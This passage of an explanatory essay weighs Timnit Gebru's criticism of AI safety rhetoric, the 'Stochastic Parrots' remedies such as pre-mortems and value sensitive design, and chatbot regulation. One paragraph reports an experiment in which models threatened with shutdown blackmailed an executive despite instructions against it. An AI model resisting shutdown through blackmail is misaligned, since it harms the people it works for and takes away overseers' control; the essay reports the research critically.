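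Gebru fears that if a chatbot says something dangerous to a child, the company may make the same excuse and blame the chatbot. The interviewer also described press reports that a military AI system had mistaken a merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material, and that an officer noticed the error just before a boarding. In such a case, Gebru would hold responsible both a company that promotes its product for work it does badly and users who prepare to act on intelligence they have not checked.

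AI companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House on 29 September, and Timnit Gebru dismissed them as a performance. In a podcast the next month, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she said that the companies' coded message is that AI will bring utopia if they control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

The opposing view is that models sometimes do harmful things nobody asked for, and that this is dangerous regardless of who profits from saying so. In a 2025 experiment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models access to the email of an invented company. The emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and models from other companies often did the same. Explicit instructions against such behaviour made blackmail less common but did not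 eliminate it. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use, but the experiment does show that a model can act against its instructions.

Gebru's explanation of the Hugging Face incident is compatible with this view. A model can pursue a goal in a way its developers did not intend, and the developers can still be at fault for leaving it connected. The law has long dealt with similar cases. The owner of a dangerous dog may have to pay for a bite because dogs act on their own, so the dog's independence is no defence. A company that has publicly warned that its models may run out of control would also find it hard to claim that the resulting harm was unforeseeable, so such warnings, if taken seriously, add to its responsibility.

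The two accounts differ more over remedies. Isolation works well for a test, but customers buy an agent so that it can use their email, files and accounts. If such an agent sometimes ignores its instructions, somebody has to make it more reliable or limit what it can do. That requires research into the agent's behaviour, and Gebru regards such research as a distraction. Liability also works poorly for the worst outcomes, because a company can't compensate people for a catastrophe that bankrupts it.

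The concerns compete for officials' time and for research money. Three survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, published in 2025, tested whether they also compete for public attention. Among 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, headlines about AI destroying humanity increased worry about that prospect but didn't reduce worry about bias or misinformation, which concerned people more to begin with. This is evidence against the claim that attention to one subject displaces attention to the other. The experiments don't test Gebru's claim about lobbying, since a company could use fear of extinction to win lenient rules even if voters cared about both.

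Many practical measures, such as records of what a system did, prompt accident reports and independent inspections, would help both a rejected applicant and somebody investigating a hacking incident. Gebru, too, wants experienced security specialists to carry out inspections. She doubts the independence of METR, which evaluates AI models, saying it shares funders and a social circle with the companies it examines. Her concern is a reason to choose inspectors more carefully, and it applies equally to bias audits that vendors pay for.

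### What became of the paper's remedies

Lawsuits come after the harm, but Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to prevent it. They recommended procedures to follow before building a model, while people are still willing to change their plans.

A pre-mortem takes an hour or two and starts by imagining that a project has failed. Bender and colleagues hoped it would make researchers consider a model's worst performance as well as its average and its best. The psychologist Gary Klein had popularised the method in business. In a 2010 experiment by Klein, Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins, 178 people assessed a plan for a flu epidemic, and a pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if a plan is bad, but the experiment did not test whether pre-mortems lead to better projects.

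There is little public evidence that the large developers hold pre-mortems before training a model. They have widely adopted a related practice, red-teaming, in which testers try to make a finished model misbehave. OpenAI used more than 50 outside experts to red-team GPT-4 in 2023. Red-teaming finds faults, but by then the company has paid for the training, so the testers are unlikely to persuade it to abandon the model.

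In value sensitive design, developers identify the people who will use a system and those who will be affected by others' use of it, such as job applicants. They work with both groups to find out what matters to them, and design the system accordingly. The techniques include written scenarios, prompt cards and panels of people with direct experience of the problem. Batya Friedman, who co-wrote the proposal for data statements with Bender, had been developing the approach since the 1990s.

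The closest well-documented attempt by a large developer is probably Collective Constitutional AI, by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. In 2023 about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model to follow the result. That model showed less bias on nine social dimensions of the BBQ benchmark than one trained on the company's own rules, and did about as well in language and mathematics. There is little other direct evidence that consulting the public changes a model. But the participants roughly represented the American population, not the people most likely to suffer harm, and they chose rules for a product that Anthropic had already decided to build. BBQ scores are also weak evidence of how a system treats people in use.

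A law can make such procedures compulsory. The EU AI Act will require public bodies and some companies to assess which groups a high-risk system may harm, and to plan what they will do if that happens, before they use it. Lawmakers agreed to postpone this and other duties. Colorado dropped its version before it took effect, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

"Stochastic Parrots" uses its strongest language about imitation, calling work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development", where researchers must understand the effects well enough to prevent foreseeable harm. A bright line normally means a limit that nobody may cross, but the rest of the sentence asks only for caution. If it was meant as a ban, it has failed completely, because developers have given chatbots names, voices and personalities, and some sell them as companions. The weaker demand, that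 research come first, has fared little better, since the main studies of emotional reliance came after hundreds of millions of people had started using the products.

Lawmakers have settled for requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The EU has required this since August 2026, unless it is obvious. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires it of companion chatbots that could mislead a reasonable person, with a reminder every three hours for users known to be children. Disclosure does little about emotional reliance, which seldom depends on believing the chatbot is human. The California law also requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and allows people to sue if a violation injures them.
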